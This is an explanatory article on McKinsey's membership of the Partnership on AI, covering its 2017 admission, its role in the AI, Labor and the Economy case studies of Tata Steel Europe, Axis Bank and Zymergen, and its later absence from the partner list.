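# McKinsey's membership of the Partnership on AI

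## How McKinsey joined in 2017 and what membership involved

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a US nonprofit that brings companies, universities and civil society groups together to study artificial intelligence and recommend good practice for building and using it. The management consulting firm McKinsey & Company joined in May 2017, in PAI's first large intake of member organizations, which PAI calls Partners. McKinsey is no longer on PAI's partner list. There is little public information about its time as a member, and most of it concerns a single programme on AI and jobs.

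### PAI before McKinsey

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft founded PAI and announced it in New York on 28 September 2016. Parloff (2016) covered the launch for Fortune in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*. In their press release, which AmCham Norway reprinted as *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*, the companies said PAI would advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices for the field. Members would publish research under an open license on subjects such as fairness, privacy and the reliability of AI systems. The founders would supply money and research resources. They did not intend PAI to lobby governments, and they promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on its board.

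One of the founders' stated reasons was public trust. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, argued on DeepMind's behalf that AI's potential depended on public engagement, transparency and ethical discussion as well as good algorithms and data. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, PAI's co-chair, promised a "fiercely independent" nonprofit in an interview for Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Xconomy reported that the founders had pledged several years of funding but would not disclose the amount.

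PAI filled its board in January 2017, when Apple joined. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) quoted PAI's update, which named all twelve directors. Six came from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. The other six came from OpenAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the University of California, Berkeley, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. PAI usually counts Apple as a founder, so founders already held every company seat when McKinsey joined four months later.

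McKinsey was in a different business from the founders, advising companies, governments and nonprofits. In its profile on PAI's website, *McKinsey & Co*, the firm said it helped clients "capture the opportunities in AI" through its analytics units, including QuantumBlack, an analytics company it had acquired. It also has an in-house research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), which publishes research on how AI and automation affect jobs, business, the economy and society.

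### The Chicago retreat and the May 2017 announcement

Sometime before mid-May 2017, the board of the Partnership on AI (PAI) held a two-day retreat in Chicago to choose PAI's first activities. James Manyika, a McKinsey senior partner and the director of the McKinsey Global Institute, attended, as did the investigative journalist Julia Angwin and the Harvard economist Sendhil Mullainathan. PAI described the retreat when it announced that McKinsey had joined, and thanked the three outsiders for "valuable insights" but did not say what they had discussed.

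PAI did not connect Manyika's visit with McKinsey's admission, though the two may well be related. It called Manyika an external guest and gave no date for the board's decision on McKinsey, which could have come before, during or after the retreat. An invitation to Chicago did not imply membership, since Mullainathan's university was not among the organizations that joined.

The announcement came on Tuesday, 16 May 2017. PAI admitted twenty-two organizations, eight of them for-profit:

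- eBay, Intel, McKinsey & Company, Salesforce, SAP, Sony, Zalando and the start-up Cogitai.

The fourteen nonprofit Partners were a more varied group:

- AI research and policy institutes: the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the AI Forum of New Zealand.
- Groups working on rights, privacy and the social side of technology: the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Internet and Society in India, the Data & Society Research Institute, Digital Asia Hub, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Future of Privacy Forum, Human Rights Watch, and Upturn.
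- UNICEF and the XPRIZE Foundation.

Data & Society (2017) posted its own notice that day, which listed McKinsey among the new Partners. SiliconANGLE's *Partnership on AI adds eBay, Intel, Salesforce and SAP* (2017) put the number of nonprofits at sixteen. That cannot be right, because sixteen nonprofits and eight companies would make twenty-four newcomers.

The twenty-two newcomers brought the Partnership on AI to thirty-two Partners, with fifteen companies, including McKinsey, and seventeen nonprofits. The existing Partners were three nonprofits (AAAI, the ACLU and OpenAI) and seven founding companies, if Apple is included and Google and DeepMind are counted separately. The Partnership also gave the figure of thirty-two that autumn, when it announced twenty-one more Partners, including another consulting firm, Accenture.

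PAI wrote in May that the new organizations' "named representatives" would work with its board, and it introduced seven of them, including Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, Richard Socher of Salesforce, Yinyin Liu of Intel, Markus Noga of SAP and Chris Fabian of UNICEF. It introduced nobody from McKinsey, but this probably means little, because it also introduced nobody from eBay, Zalando or Cogitai. The announcement mentions Manyika only as a guest of the board, so it doesn't show who represented McKinsey inside PAI during 2017.

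### How an organization became a Partner

The Partnership on AI (PAI) sets out its membership terms on the *Transparency and Governance* page of its website. An organization may apply at any time of year, and the board must approve its application. Each for-profit Partner then makes an annual charitable contribution. PAI mentions no such payment for nonprofit Partners.

That page is undated and current, so it is weak evidence for 2017. The Partnership on AI's older website had the same text with "Facebook" in place of "Meta", so the wording predates that company's change of name in 2021. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, also on the older site and from about 2021, calls the payments "membership dues". Nothing shows that the application procedure or the annual payment was in place in McKinsey's first year.

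Entry may have been less formal at first. The Future of Privacy Forum, which also joined in May 2017, wrote in *FPF Joins Leading Civil Society Groups, Academics and Companies* that it had been "invited to join". That month, PAI simply advised interested organizations to get in touch. At one point afterwards, PAI turned away new inquiries on its *Membership* page and told visitors to check back in early 2021. McKinsey may have applied, or PAI may have approached McKinsey. McKinsey did not explain which in its blog post on joining.

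### What Partners did

Partners took part mainly through Working Groups, which the Partnership on AI called "the Partnership's first line of programs" in *"AI, Labor, and the Economy" Working Group launches in New York City* (2018). People from Partner organizations met in these groups to talk frankly, design and commission research, and suggest best practices.

McKinsey had no Working Group to join for its first eleven months as a Partner. PAI had no executive director when McKinsey joined, and when it announced its first, Terah Lyons, in the autumn, it had not yet set up the Working Groups. In *The Partnership on AI*, Heer (2018), a computer scientist who represented the Association for Computing Machinery at PAI, wrote that Partners held a kick-off meeting in Berlin in October 2017, and that surveys of the membership afterwards led to three groups. These covered safety-critical AI; fairness,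 transparency and accountability; and labor and the economy. The labor group launched first, on 25 April 2018, with people from more than 25 organizations.

The three groups grew quickly, and had over 150 participants in total by the time PAI published their charters in *Working Group Charters*. The members wrote the charters themselves. Heer's group, on fairness, met in London in May 2018 and at Princeton that August. It split its work into four projects, ranging from introductory papers to an effort to bring under-represented communities into technology policy. PAI added two more groups in November 2018, according to its *Building a Community of Practice*.

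### What membership did not give

PAI treats its primary corporate funding as general operating support and legally classes it as a charitable gift, with no goods or services in return. Under this rule, a corporate Partner cannot pay for a particular study. PAI says it wants to keep corporate funders from having "undue influence" on its agenda or on particular programs.

Membership did not come with a board seat either. PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and nonprofits. This is the only governance rule that was certainly in place when McKinsey joined, since the founders had promised equal representation in September 2016 and PAI had filled the seats six and six by January. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a digest of PAI's tax filings for 2017 to 2024, lists each year's directors. Neither Manyika nor Michael Chui, the MGI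 partner who later co-chaired the labor group, is among them.

A board seat would have carried limited power. PAI's directors approve its overall strategy and research framework and oversee its finances, but under the current rules they do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. PAI says that partners as a body "contribute, but never individually dictate".

### What McKinsey paid

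McKinsey's contribution is not public. ProPublica lists only PAI's annual totals, with no breakdown by donor. PAI received $7.45 million in contributions in 2017 and spent $0.83 million, then received $10.25 million in 2018 and spent $2.99 million. The founders were making multi-year grants in this period, so the totals don't indicate what a later, smaller contributor like McKinsey paid.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) posts its tax returns and annual reports only from 2019 onward, which leaves out McKinsey's first two years as a member. PAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers 2020, lists total revenue of $7.72 million. By the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), the published breakdown had shrunk to two percentages, with 53% of revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy.

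### What became of the four initiatives

When PAI announced the new Partners in May 2017, it also said its board had decided on four initiatives: the Working Groups, a Civil Society Fellowship program, a best-paper award, and a series of "AI Grand Challenges". PAI had only decided to go ahead with the Working Groups and the fellowship, although SiliconANGLE reported that it had "launched" the groups and created the fellowship.

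The Working Groups are the clear success of the four. The best-paper award also happened, in a narrower form. PAI had planned a prize called "AI, People, and Society" across several conferences, but instead it sponsored the prizes at one, the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, which AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery run together. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Best Paper Award*, a paper on the dangers of talking about an "AI race" won one of them. AIES also credits PAI's sponsorship for a later pair of awards. One of those went to Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini for a study of what happens when auditors publicly name companies whose AI products give biased results.

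The fellowship is harder to find. PAI said the fellowship was meant to help people at nonprofits who wanted to collaborate on AI and society. The closest match is the research residency in PAI's *Call for Applications*, from about early 2019. Fellows would spend six months to two years at PAI's San Francisco office, and those from civil society, advocacy and academic institutions would get financial support. But the residency was open to researchers of every kind, and PAI did not present it as the fellowship it had announced in 2017.

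PAI seems never to have run the Grand Challenges series. *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's timeline of its first ten years, lists neither the series nor the Civil Society Fellowship. The idea did continue on a smaller scale. Heer described a "Grand Challenges" project within the fairness group, whose members intended to create contests or endorse existing ones, and PAI's timeline includes a Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2019.

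### Would the recommendations hold against members' interests?

Benjamin Romano reported the May 2017 announcement in Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017). He ended the article by wondering how much influence recruits like Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation would have over PAI's positions, especially where a recommendation might hurt the member companies' business.

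Under PAI's governance rules, directors may not dictate findings or recommendations, even when these are "not aligned with the profit interests of founding companies", and corporate money is not tied to specific projects. If PAI follows these rules, they guard against the crudest kinds of influence, such as a funder commissioning a convenient study or a director blocking an awkward one.

The rules do not fully answer Romano's worry, though. More than half of PAI's revenue in 2025 came from companies, so PAI has reason to want its corporate members to stay, whatever their gifts are for. The rules also do not require Partners to follow PAI's recommendations, so a company could attend the discussions, disagree with the result and carry on as before. And the rules restrict funders and directors, but the Partners' employees did much of the early work on best practices in the Working Groups. One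 of the two co-chairs of the group on labor and the economy worked for McKinsey.

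## McKinsey's part in the work on AI, labor and the economy

Michael Chui of McKinsey co-chaired the Partnership on AI's "AI, Labor, and the Economy" working group with Elonnai Hickok, chief operating officer of the Centre for Internet and Society in India. By the time the Partnership announced the group, its members had spent a day in New York planning projects. The Partnership acknowledged that there were "myriad views" on what a good outcome for workers would look like, and said the group would study the question empirically.

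The main result was the *AI, Labor, and the Economy Case Study Compendium*, which the Partnership on AI published in 2019. It consists of a synthesis and three longer studies of companies using AI. The companies were Tata Steel Europe, which makes steel at IJmuiden in the Netherlands; Axis Bank, one of India's largest private banks; and Zymergen, a Californian start-up that engineered microbes for industry. Economists at the time could not find a clear effect of AI in productivity statistics, and forecasts of its effect on jobs contradicted each other. The group hoped that studying individual companies would give a more concrete picture.

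### How the group made the Compendium

Members of the Labor Working Group proposed more than 100 candidates. According to Partnership on AI's *Methodology*, the final three were willing to take part and differed in size, country and industry. The group found them through its members' existing relationships, so they were not a random sample.

The work took six months, in late 2018 and early 2019, and relied mainly on 25 interviews. Ten were with employees of Tata Steel Europe: three senior executives, a plant manager, a technical director, a project manager and four data and automation specialists. For Axis Bank, the group interviewed four of the bank's executives and one employee of the company that built its chatbot. The ten people interviewed at Zymergen were three executives, two business development staff, a data scientist and four other scientists. Group members also searched the literature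 and talked to industry experts.

Chui was one of three project leaders, with Hickok and Madeleine Clare Elish of the research institute Data & Society. Each study had a lead author from outside McKinsey:

- Tata Steel Europe: Lars Jensen of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP).
- Axis Bank: Hickok.
- Zymergen: Tithi Chattopadhyay of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

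Four McKinsey employees, Arif Cam, Turker Coskun, Travers Nisbet and Eric Schreiber, supported the lead authors. The Partnership on AI did not explain what their support involved or who worked on which study, but it called McKinsey "a co-author of the case studies". Counting Chui, five people from McKinsey appear in the acknowledgements, more than from any other Partner.

Partnership on AI also used McKinsey's research for some of the background. Its *Tata Steel Europe* (2019) takes a figure on the age of European steel plants from a McKinsey presentation, and its *Axis Bank* (2019) takes the growth of digital banking from a McKinsey survey. Chui moderated Partnership on AI's *AI and the Future of Work Webinar* on 21 June 2019, where the results were presented.

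### Tata Steel Europe: higher profits, same staffing

The business results in the Compendium are the companies' own figures. A footnote in Partnership on AI's *Compendium Synthesis* makes clear that they are not independent analyses.

Tata's managers credited their analytics program with raising EBITDA by about 13% without changing production staffing. EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) is a rough measure of the cash a business generates. It also rises with steel prices and sales volumes, so comparisons between years can mislead, as the Partnership on AI pointed out. Each analytics project had its own financial target, and managers may have added up the estimated gains to reach 13%, but the study contains no calculation.

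About half of the program's benefits came from savings on raw materials and another 30% from better yields. According to the Partnership on AI, the projects usually paid for themselves in one to two years, compared with four to six for plant equipment. Tata reported no savings from cutting labor. It trained about 200 existing employees to develop, manage or understand the models, and knew of no job reductions due to the program in its first two years.

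The Partnership on AI concluded that the lack of layoffs was "largely due to the unionization of the workforce". Between 35% and 40% of workers at IJmuiden belonged to a union. But the same study gives two other plausible explanations. Managers chose projects targeting raw materials because these were the plant's largest cost, and older forms of automation had already removed most of the easily removed jobs. Twenty-five years earlier, IJmuiden had made 3 million tons of steel a year with 23,000 workers. By 2018 it made 7 million tons with 9,000, almost six times as much per worker.

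The Compendium does anticipate that AI will affect employment later. More than half of Tata Steel Europe's workforce was over 50, so the company could shrink its workforce by not replacing people who retired. The finding of no layoffs covers only the program's early phase and is little evidence of the plant's longer-term employment.

### Zymergen: more experiments with smaller teams

Zymergen redesigned microbes so that its clients could make chemicals and other products more cheaply. Its software recommended genetic changes, and a largely robotic laboratory tested them. In Partnership on AI's *Zymergen* (2021), a later copy of the 2019 study, the company reported running about 1,000 experiments a week. A conventional lab could run 10 to 100, so the Compendium's "tenfold" figure compares Zymergen with the top of that range.

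Most of this gain came from the robots. Zymergen ran one direct test of its recommendation software, where the software and a human scientist each proposed 100 strains for a client. The software's strains improved more on average and included the best one. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one test against one scientist, and Zymergen's scientists were still heavily involved in the company's normal work.

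Zymergen's core research teams had about six people, half the usual twelve. But the company also had data scientists, engineers and lab technicians who each worked across several projects. After counting their time, the Partnership on AI estimated that a project needed about 25% fewer people, rather than 50%.

Zymergen's core teams were smaller than conventional ones mainly because they had fewer junior staff. Conventional teams were about 30% scientists, who typically had doctorates, and 70% research associates, who typically had a bachelor's or master's degree. Zymergen's core teams had equal numbers of each. A conventional team of twelve would therefore have about four scientists and eight associates, while Zymergen's team of six would have three of each. Zymergen was growing and had not reduced its own workforce, but a co-founder told the interviewers that there was "a lot of anxiety"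 among staff about their jobs in the long term.

### Axis Bank: no layoffs, but 190 fewer positions

Axis Bank is the only case where positions clearly disappeared, and it is hard to tell how much AI contributed.

Axis Bank paid an outside vendor to answer customers' emails, calls and live chats. Its customer base was growing by 18% a year, and the Partnership on AI reported that the bank would have had to double its service agents within four years to keep up. Axis hired a developer to build a chatbot, Axis Aha!, and tested it on the public for four hours in December 2017. The chatbot resolved 51% of queries without a human. Axis spent several more months on it, released it to all customers in May 2018, and reported a rate above 90% for banking queries by June.

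The table compares the last quarter of 2017 with the last quarter of 2018, using the bank's figures.

| Measure | Late 2017 | Late 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email agents | about 250 | about 60 | down 76% |
| All vendor staff serving Axis | about 1,520 | about 1,330 | down 12.5% |
| Customer inquiries | not given | not given | up 10% |
| Vendor costs | not given | not given | down 26% |

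The Partnership on AI attributed the fall in costs mainly to the smaller email team, but did not explain why costs fell twice as fast as total staffing. The saving does not include the cost of developing and maintaining the new tools, which the authors did not know.

Besides the chatbot, Axis had introduced a self-service question page and live chat with human agents, and had improved its automated phone menu. Automated channels handled 2.7 million more inquiries than a year earlier, and the chatbot accounted for 9% of the increase, or roughly 240,000. It may have mattered more to the email team than this share suggests, because it worked in English and mostly took questions that customers would otherwise have emailed. These figures don't show how many of the 190 positions would have remained without the chatbot.

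Axis said the vendor had moved the email agents to other work, for Axis or for other clients. The authors could not interview anyone at the vendor to confirm this. Axis also said its phone and chat teams had stayed the same size, so an email agent who joined one of them must have filled a vacancy. Overall, the Axis account had 190 fewer jobs.

In the Compendium, the Partnership on AI wrote that there were "no reported layoffs to date" across the three cases, but also that it had observed "direct workforce reductions" in one of them. Both statements can be true because Axis did not dismiss its own employees, and it said that the vendor had found other work for the agents. "No reported layoffs" is technically accurate, but it leaves out the loss of the agents' positions, which was the largest job effect in the Compendium.

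The project created few lasting jobs. All 40 people at the chatbot developer worked on it for six months, but only two received permanent jobs supporting it. At the bank, between six and eleven employees changed duties. The project may have had a larger effect on employment by allowing Axis to avoid hiring. If its forecast was right, Axis would otherwise have had to double the workforce, adding about 1,500 agents.

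The authors thought language would protect the call center, since 60% of its inquiries were not in English. An Axis executive said it "may never go away in the Indian context". In August 2020 Axis introduced a voice assistant that could speak English, Hindi and a mixture of the two, according to ATM Marketplace's *Axis Bank launches AI voice assistant* (2020). Axis said the assistant would let employees concentrate on more complicated queries. The call center had supported six or seven languages at the time of the study, so adding Hindi covered only some of the non-English inquiries.

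### How reliable are the findings?

The biggest problem is that the group studied AI's effect on workers mainly by asking managers. It did not interview steel plant operators, customer service agents or lab technicians. It also interviewed no union representatives, although PAI gave Tata's unions most of the credit for preventing layoffs.

The choice of companies probably made the results look better too. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that companies might be more willing to discuss AI projects that had succeeded, especially if the projects had not harmed their workers.

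AI's effects are also hard to separate from those of other changes at the companies. Tata was moving its data to the cloud, Axis was opening new service channels and Zymergen was using robots. Partnership on AI's *What are AI's Real-World Impacts on Labor and the Economy?* states that the gains could not be attributed solely to AI. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The Zymergen study puts data scientists and software engineers at roughly 30% of the workforce, but elsewhere gives only 17% for all the shared services outside the robotic lab.

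PAI had a reasonable argument for using personal connections. It said they allowed "an elevated level of trust and candor", and some of the material supports this. Axis provided unflattering staffing figures, and Zymergen's co-founder was open about employees' fears. A researcher without an introduction might have learned much less. But a good relationship with managers can't replace the accounts of the people whose jobs changed. PAI itself recommended research with affected workers, and says it released a study in September 2022 that drew on interviews with frontline workers in India and sub-Saharan Africa.

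The Compendium is more reliable on how managers introduced AI, since the group's interviews were with managers. All three companies found that staff or customers had to trust a system before it was useful. One IJmuiden plant manager made data scientists spend two days a week inside the steel plant, and the teams there often preferred simpler models that operators could understand. Zymergen's scientists wanted to know why the software had recommended an experiment. These findings are useful to a company adopting AI and are close to the sort of advice McKinsey sells, but there is no evidence that McKinsey's staff chose this emphasis.

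### McKinsey's ties to the companies

McKinsey was an investor in Zymergen, so it had a financial interest in a company whose productivity it was helping to assess. The figures came from Zymergen's management. PAI disclosed the investment in both the synthesis and its study of the company, but not the size of the stake. Zymergen had raised $174 million by autumn 2018 and announced another $400 million that December. The study came out too late to help with the December round, and its lead author worked at Princeton.

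McKinsey had also worked with Tata Steel, the parent company of Tata Steel Europe. On its website, Tata describes a plan from early 2017 to use analytics at one of its steel plants in India. Data scientists from Tata Steel and McKinsey built a model together to help operators heat more batches of steel to the right temperature. This looks like client work, but it did not take place at IJmuiden, and PAI described the IJmuiden program as internally developed.

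The Partnership on AI (PAI) did not mention the Indian project in its methodology or state whether any of the three companies was a McKinsey client. It should have, because the group found its subjects through members' relationships. McKinsey may have suggested Tata or Zymergen, but PAI did not publish who nominated them.

### What happened to Zymergen

Zymergen raised about $530 million when it went public in April 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2023. A court approved its liquidation plan in early 2024. That September, it agreed to pay $30 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that it had misled investors in the offering. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, according to BCLP's *SEC penalizes company for "unsupported hype"* (2024).

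The charges concerned Hyaline, a film for electronic displays and Zymergen's only product on sale. Govind (2024), in *Zymergen Pays $30 Million to Settle SEC's Misleading IPO Charges*, reported that the company had used flawed assumptions to claim a $1 billion market for the film. Investors also sued. Bloomberg Law's *Big Banks Settle Zymergen IPO Investor Suit for $125 Million* (2026) reported that Zymergen's underwriters, executives, directors and three early investors agreed in March 2026 to a $125 million settlement, which still needed a judge's approval. McKinsey was not among the three investors, which were SoftBank's investment arm, DCVC and True Ventures.

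None of this shows that Zymergen's laboratory figures were wrong. The SEC's case was about sales forecasts for a product, while the Compendium mostly examined Zymergen's work for clients, which made up 80% of its projects in 2018. But the episode makes the Compendium's reliance on the company's own figures more uncomfortable, and shows that a tenfold increase in experiments is little evidence that a company, and the jobs in it, will last.

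### McKinsey in PAI's later work on labor

The Labor Working Group, which PAI later called an Expert Group, also produced PAI's *Framework for Promoting Workforce Well-being in the AI-Integrated Workplace*, a guide to protecting workers' rights, health, finances and sense of purpose when an employer introduces AI. The acknowledgements name Hickok and seven other people, but not Chui or any of the four McKinsey employees who had worked on the Compendium. PAI did not give the contributors' affiliations or name everyone at an August 2019 workshop that provided input, so somebody from McKinsey may still have taken part.

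PAI's next large labor project was its Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity, released in 2023, which include a method for assessing how an AI system will affect jobs. A steering committee worked on them from 2020 to 2023. PAI mentioned that committee when it announced a new one in 2026 but did not list the earlier committee's members, so McKinsey's role in the guidelines is unclear.

PAI named all nineteen inaugural members of its new Labor and Economy Steering Committee, and none is from McKinsey. Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a member, as does UNDP, whose analyst led the Tata study. Four members come from unions or other workers' organizations, which had no one among the Compendium's project leaders or lead authors.

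## How McKinsey presented its membership, and its later absence from the partner list

McKinsey wrote about joining the Partnership on AI (PAI) in a blog post in June 2017, a month after PAI's announcement. The post made a public-interest case for membership and promoted the firm's AI business.

James Manyika made the public-interest case, telling McKinsey that the firm wanted AI that "doesn't further entrench bias, discrimination, or inequality". He also expected every sector of the economy to rely on AI, and thought chief executives and policymakers should take it seriously. Michael Chui suspected many people didn't know that McKinsey was already working with clients on AI. According to the post, the firm had over 2,000 client engagements in two years, a figure that covers analytics as well as AI. McKinsey gave no separate number for AI.

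Manyika's worry applied to some of McKinsey's examples, including pricing, fraud prevention and talent retention, where a model trained on skewed data can treat some groups worse than others. The post did not explain how McKinsey checked for this, or whether joining PAI would change how it did such projects.

McKinsey's one commitment concerned the best practices PAI would develop, "which McKinsey will help shape and share in its own work". This is vague, since a consultant can share a practice with a client without insisting on it. But with about 1,000 engagements a year, McKinsey could have brought PAI's advice to many companies that would never join PAI themselves, which was probably the best argument for admitting a consulting firm.

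### Was McKinsey the "first non-pure tech firm"?

Chui said McKinsey was proud to join, "especially as the first non-pure tech firm". That claim is hard to defend, because eBay, Sony and Zalando joined at the same time, and Amazon was one of PAI's founders. All four depend heavily on technology, but none is a "pure" tech firm in any ordinary sense. eBay runs a marketplace, Sony makes films and music as well as electronics, Zalando sells clothes and shoes online, and Amazon began as a bookseller.

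McKinsey was PAI's only consulting firm until Accenture joined that autumn. It could have made this narrower claim, and Chui may have meant something like it.

### The profile on PAI's website

The firm's profile on PAI's older website, *McKinsey & Co*, is more commercial than the blog post. In it, McKinsey offers to help clients "capture the opportunities in AI", but the profile does not mention any risk from AI or what McKinsey hoped to do at PAI. Only a sentence about MGI's research comes close to describing a contribution.

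The accounting and consulting firm EY was also a Partner for a time. Its global AI leader, Nigel Duffy, presented membership as evidence of EY's expertise, which McKinsey's profile did not do. Partnership on AI quoted him on the same website complaining that people talked about unethical AI without explaining how to build a trustworthy system. He said EY was "proactively addressing the 'how'" through its involvement with PAI and its own AI advisory board.

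### A contribution, or good publicity?

McKinsey had an obvious commercial reason to join. It sold advice on AI, and membership associated it with a nonprofit that recommended good practice and counted Human Rights Watch and UNICEF among its Partners. McKinsey used its blog post about joining to tell readers about its AI services. Publicizing membership was normal, though. eBay, which was not selling AI advice, reprinted PAI's press release in *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*, under a line about its own part in it.

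McKinsey also did more than publicity alone would have required. Its staff helped run the Labor Working Group and produce the Case Study Compendium. McKinsey stayed on PAI's partner list for almost seven years, while most of the companies that joined with it were gone within four.

Nearly all of McKinsey's documented work for PAI dates from 2018 and 2019. After that, it mostly appears as a name on a list. Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) mentions McKinsey only at the end, where it thanks every Partner. The same is true of the reports for 2020 and 2023. These reports quote other companies, including Sony, Amazon and Intel, on the value of PAI's work. McKinsey may have contributed in ways PAI did not publish, but the evidence supports a real contribution over about two years rather than seven.

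No one knows how much McKinsey benefited from the association. No public evidence shows that a client chose the firm because it belonged to PAI. By 2019 PAI had more than 100 Partners, so membership did little to set McKinsey apart.

### Did PAI change McKinsey's client work?

In a 2017 post, McKinsey promised to share PAI's best practices, but neither that post nor the PAI reports that list the firm give an example of a recommendation changing a client project. Outsiders would find it hard to spot one, because consulting firms usually keep client work confidential. PAI also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

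McKinsey's survey report *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) found that companies were using more AI but reported no substantial increase since 2019 in their efforts to reduce any of its risks. McKinsey called this "concerningly consistent". The finding is discouraging for everyone who was promoting responsible AI in those years, including PAI. But the respondents were businesses in general, so it doesn't show whether McKinsey's own clients did better.

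### Access Now's resignation

The digital rights group Access Now addressed the wider question of whether PAI changed any of its member companies. When Access Now joined, it welcomed the chance, in *Artificial intelligence*, to work on best practices and to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, but warned that ethical principles could only be a first step. Access Now (2020) announced its resignation on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member.

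In its letter to PAI's leaders, Access Now wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It added that PAI had not encouraged companies to consult civil society regularly, and that the role of groups like Access Now was shrinking. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI's publications could not be reconciled with that position. It said, however, that it had learned from conversations with other members.

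Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had been running programs for only two years. She saw early results in "incremental choices" by corporate members, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also believed PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those issues internally, but she declined to name the companies or organizations that had taken part. On facial recognition, she said PAI decided case by case where taking a position would do the most good.

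Access Now's judgment comes from one organization after one year, and PAI was unlikely to endorse a ban while Amazon and Microsoft, both members, sold facial recognition. Still, Lyons's reply did little to rebut the main complaint, because entering a contest does not require a company to change its products, and outsiders could not check the unnamed examples. Neither side mentioned McKinsey, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about the firm.

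PAI later had stronger evidence to offer. In February 2023 it launched recommended practices for AI-generated media, and eighteen organizations had signed up by the end of that year, according to PAI's *Meeting the Moment* (2024). Supporters had to write a case study on how they applied the recommendations. PAI's 2024 annual report, *Principles to Practice*, links to sixteen of these studies, from organizations such as Adobe, the BBC, Meta and OpenAI. None is by McKinsey, which is unsurprising because the firm runs no media platform. But the studies show that PAI could get companies to describe their practices publicly when it made this a condition of taking part.

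In a July 2026 press release carried by KBEW 98 Country, PAI chief executive Rebecca Finlay said responsible AI "does not lack principles" but lacks proof of what good practice looks like. PAI is building a website where organizations will record what they have done and what effect it had, and plans to open it to the public in spring 2027.

### When McKinsey disappeared from the list

PAI thanks its Partners by name at the end of most of its annual reports, although *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) uses logos instead. The table covers five of the reports that print names and shows which of the eight companies admitted in May 2017 each one lists.

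| Report for | Published | Companies from May 2017 still listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | January 2020 | Cogitai, Intel, McKinsey, Salesforce, Sony |
| 2020 | February 2021 | Intel, McKinsey, Sony |
| 2023 | March 2024 | Intel, McKinsey, Sony |
| 2024 | February 2025 | Intel, Sony |
| 2025 | March 2026 | Intel, Sony |

McKinsey also stayed on the partner list longer than the other big advisory firms. EY was gone by February 2021, and Accenture by March 2024. An undated page on PAI's older website, which also lists McKinsey, was probably published between those dates. It uses the name Sama for one nonprofit Partner, which suggests it is later than PAI's report for 2020, where the older name, Samasource, still appears.

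McKinsey last appears on the partner list in the 2023 report, which Partnership on AI published on 1 March 2024. It is not in the 2024 report, which the organization announced on 4 February 2025, so it probably left the list during the eleven months between them.

The 2024 list is incomplete. Partnership on AI (PAI) counted 128 Partners that year but named about ten fewer. The missing organizations include the Future of Life Institute and Meedan, which are in both the 2023 and the 2025 reports. PAI could have left McKinsey out by mistake too. The copy of the report on PAI's website dates from July 2025, so PAI may have edited the list after February.

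The 2025 report makes it much less likely that McKinsey was omitted by mistake, because Partnership on AI restored the Future of Life Institute and Meedan but not McKinsey. McKinsey's listing therefore ended between March 2024 and March 2026, most likely by July 2025. McKinsey was also not among the five new Partners that Partnership on AI welcomed in spring 2026, though they included another firm that sells professional advice, the law firm DLA Piper.

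Neither McKinsey nor PAI seems to have publicly explained McKinsey's absence from the list. Two other companies, Samsung and Inflection AI, disappeared from it at the same time, and corporate Partners had dropped off before. Baidu and PayPal, for example, were on the 2019 list but not the 2020 one.

A company can also work with PAI without being on the list. Salesforce is missing from the 2025 list, but the same report quotes Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, on "our collaboration" within PAI's Enterprise AI Steering Committee. McKinsey could have a similar arrangement, but there is no evidence of one.

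### McKinsey's other AI partnerships

In February 2023, while PAI still listed it as a Partner, McKinsey joined the corporate affiliate program of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), as Stanford HAI (2023) announced. Under the program, McKinsey would bring executives from client companies to campus to meet researchers and learn about new technology. Lareina Yee, a senior partner at McKinsey, also hoped to collaborate on research into generative AI and the effects of new technologies on jobs. This arrangement offered McKinsey a more direct commercial benefit than PAI did, since contributions to PAI do not buy services.

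Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, an annual review of the field, also cites a McKinsey survey on responsible AI. Of the business leaders who responded, 64% named inaccuracy as a concern, 63% regulatory compliance and 60% cybersecurity, but not all were acting on the risks they named. McKinsey had reported much the same gap between concern and action in 2022.

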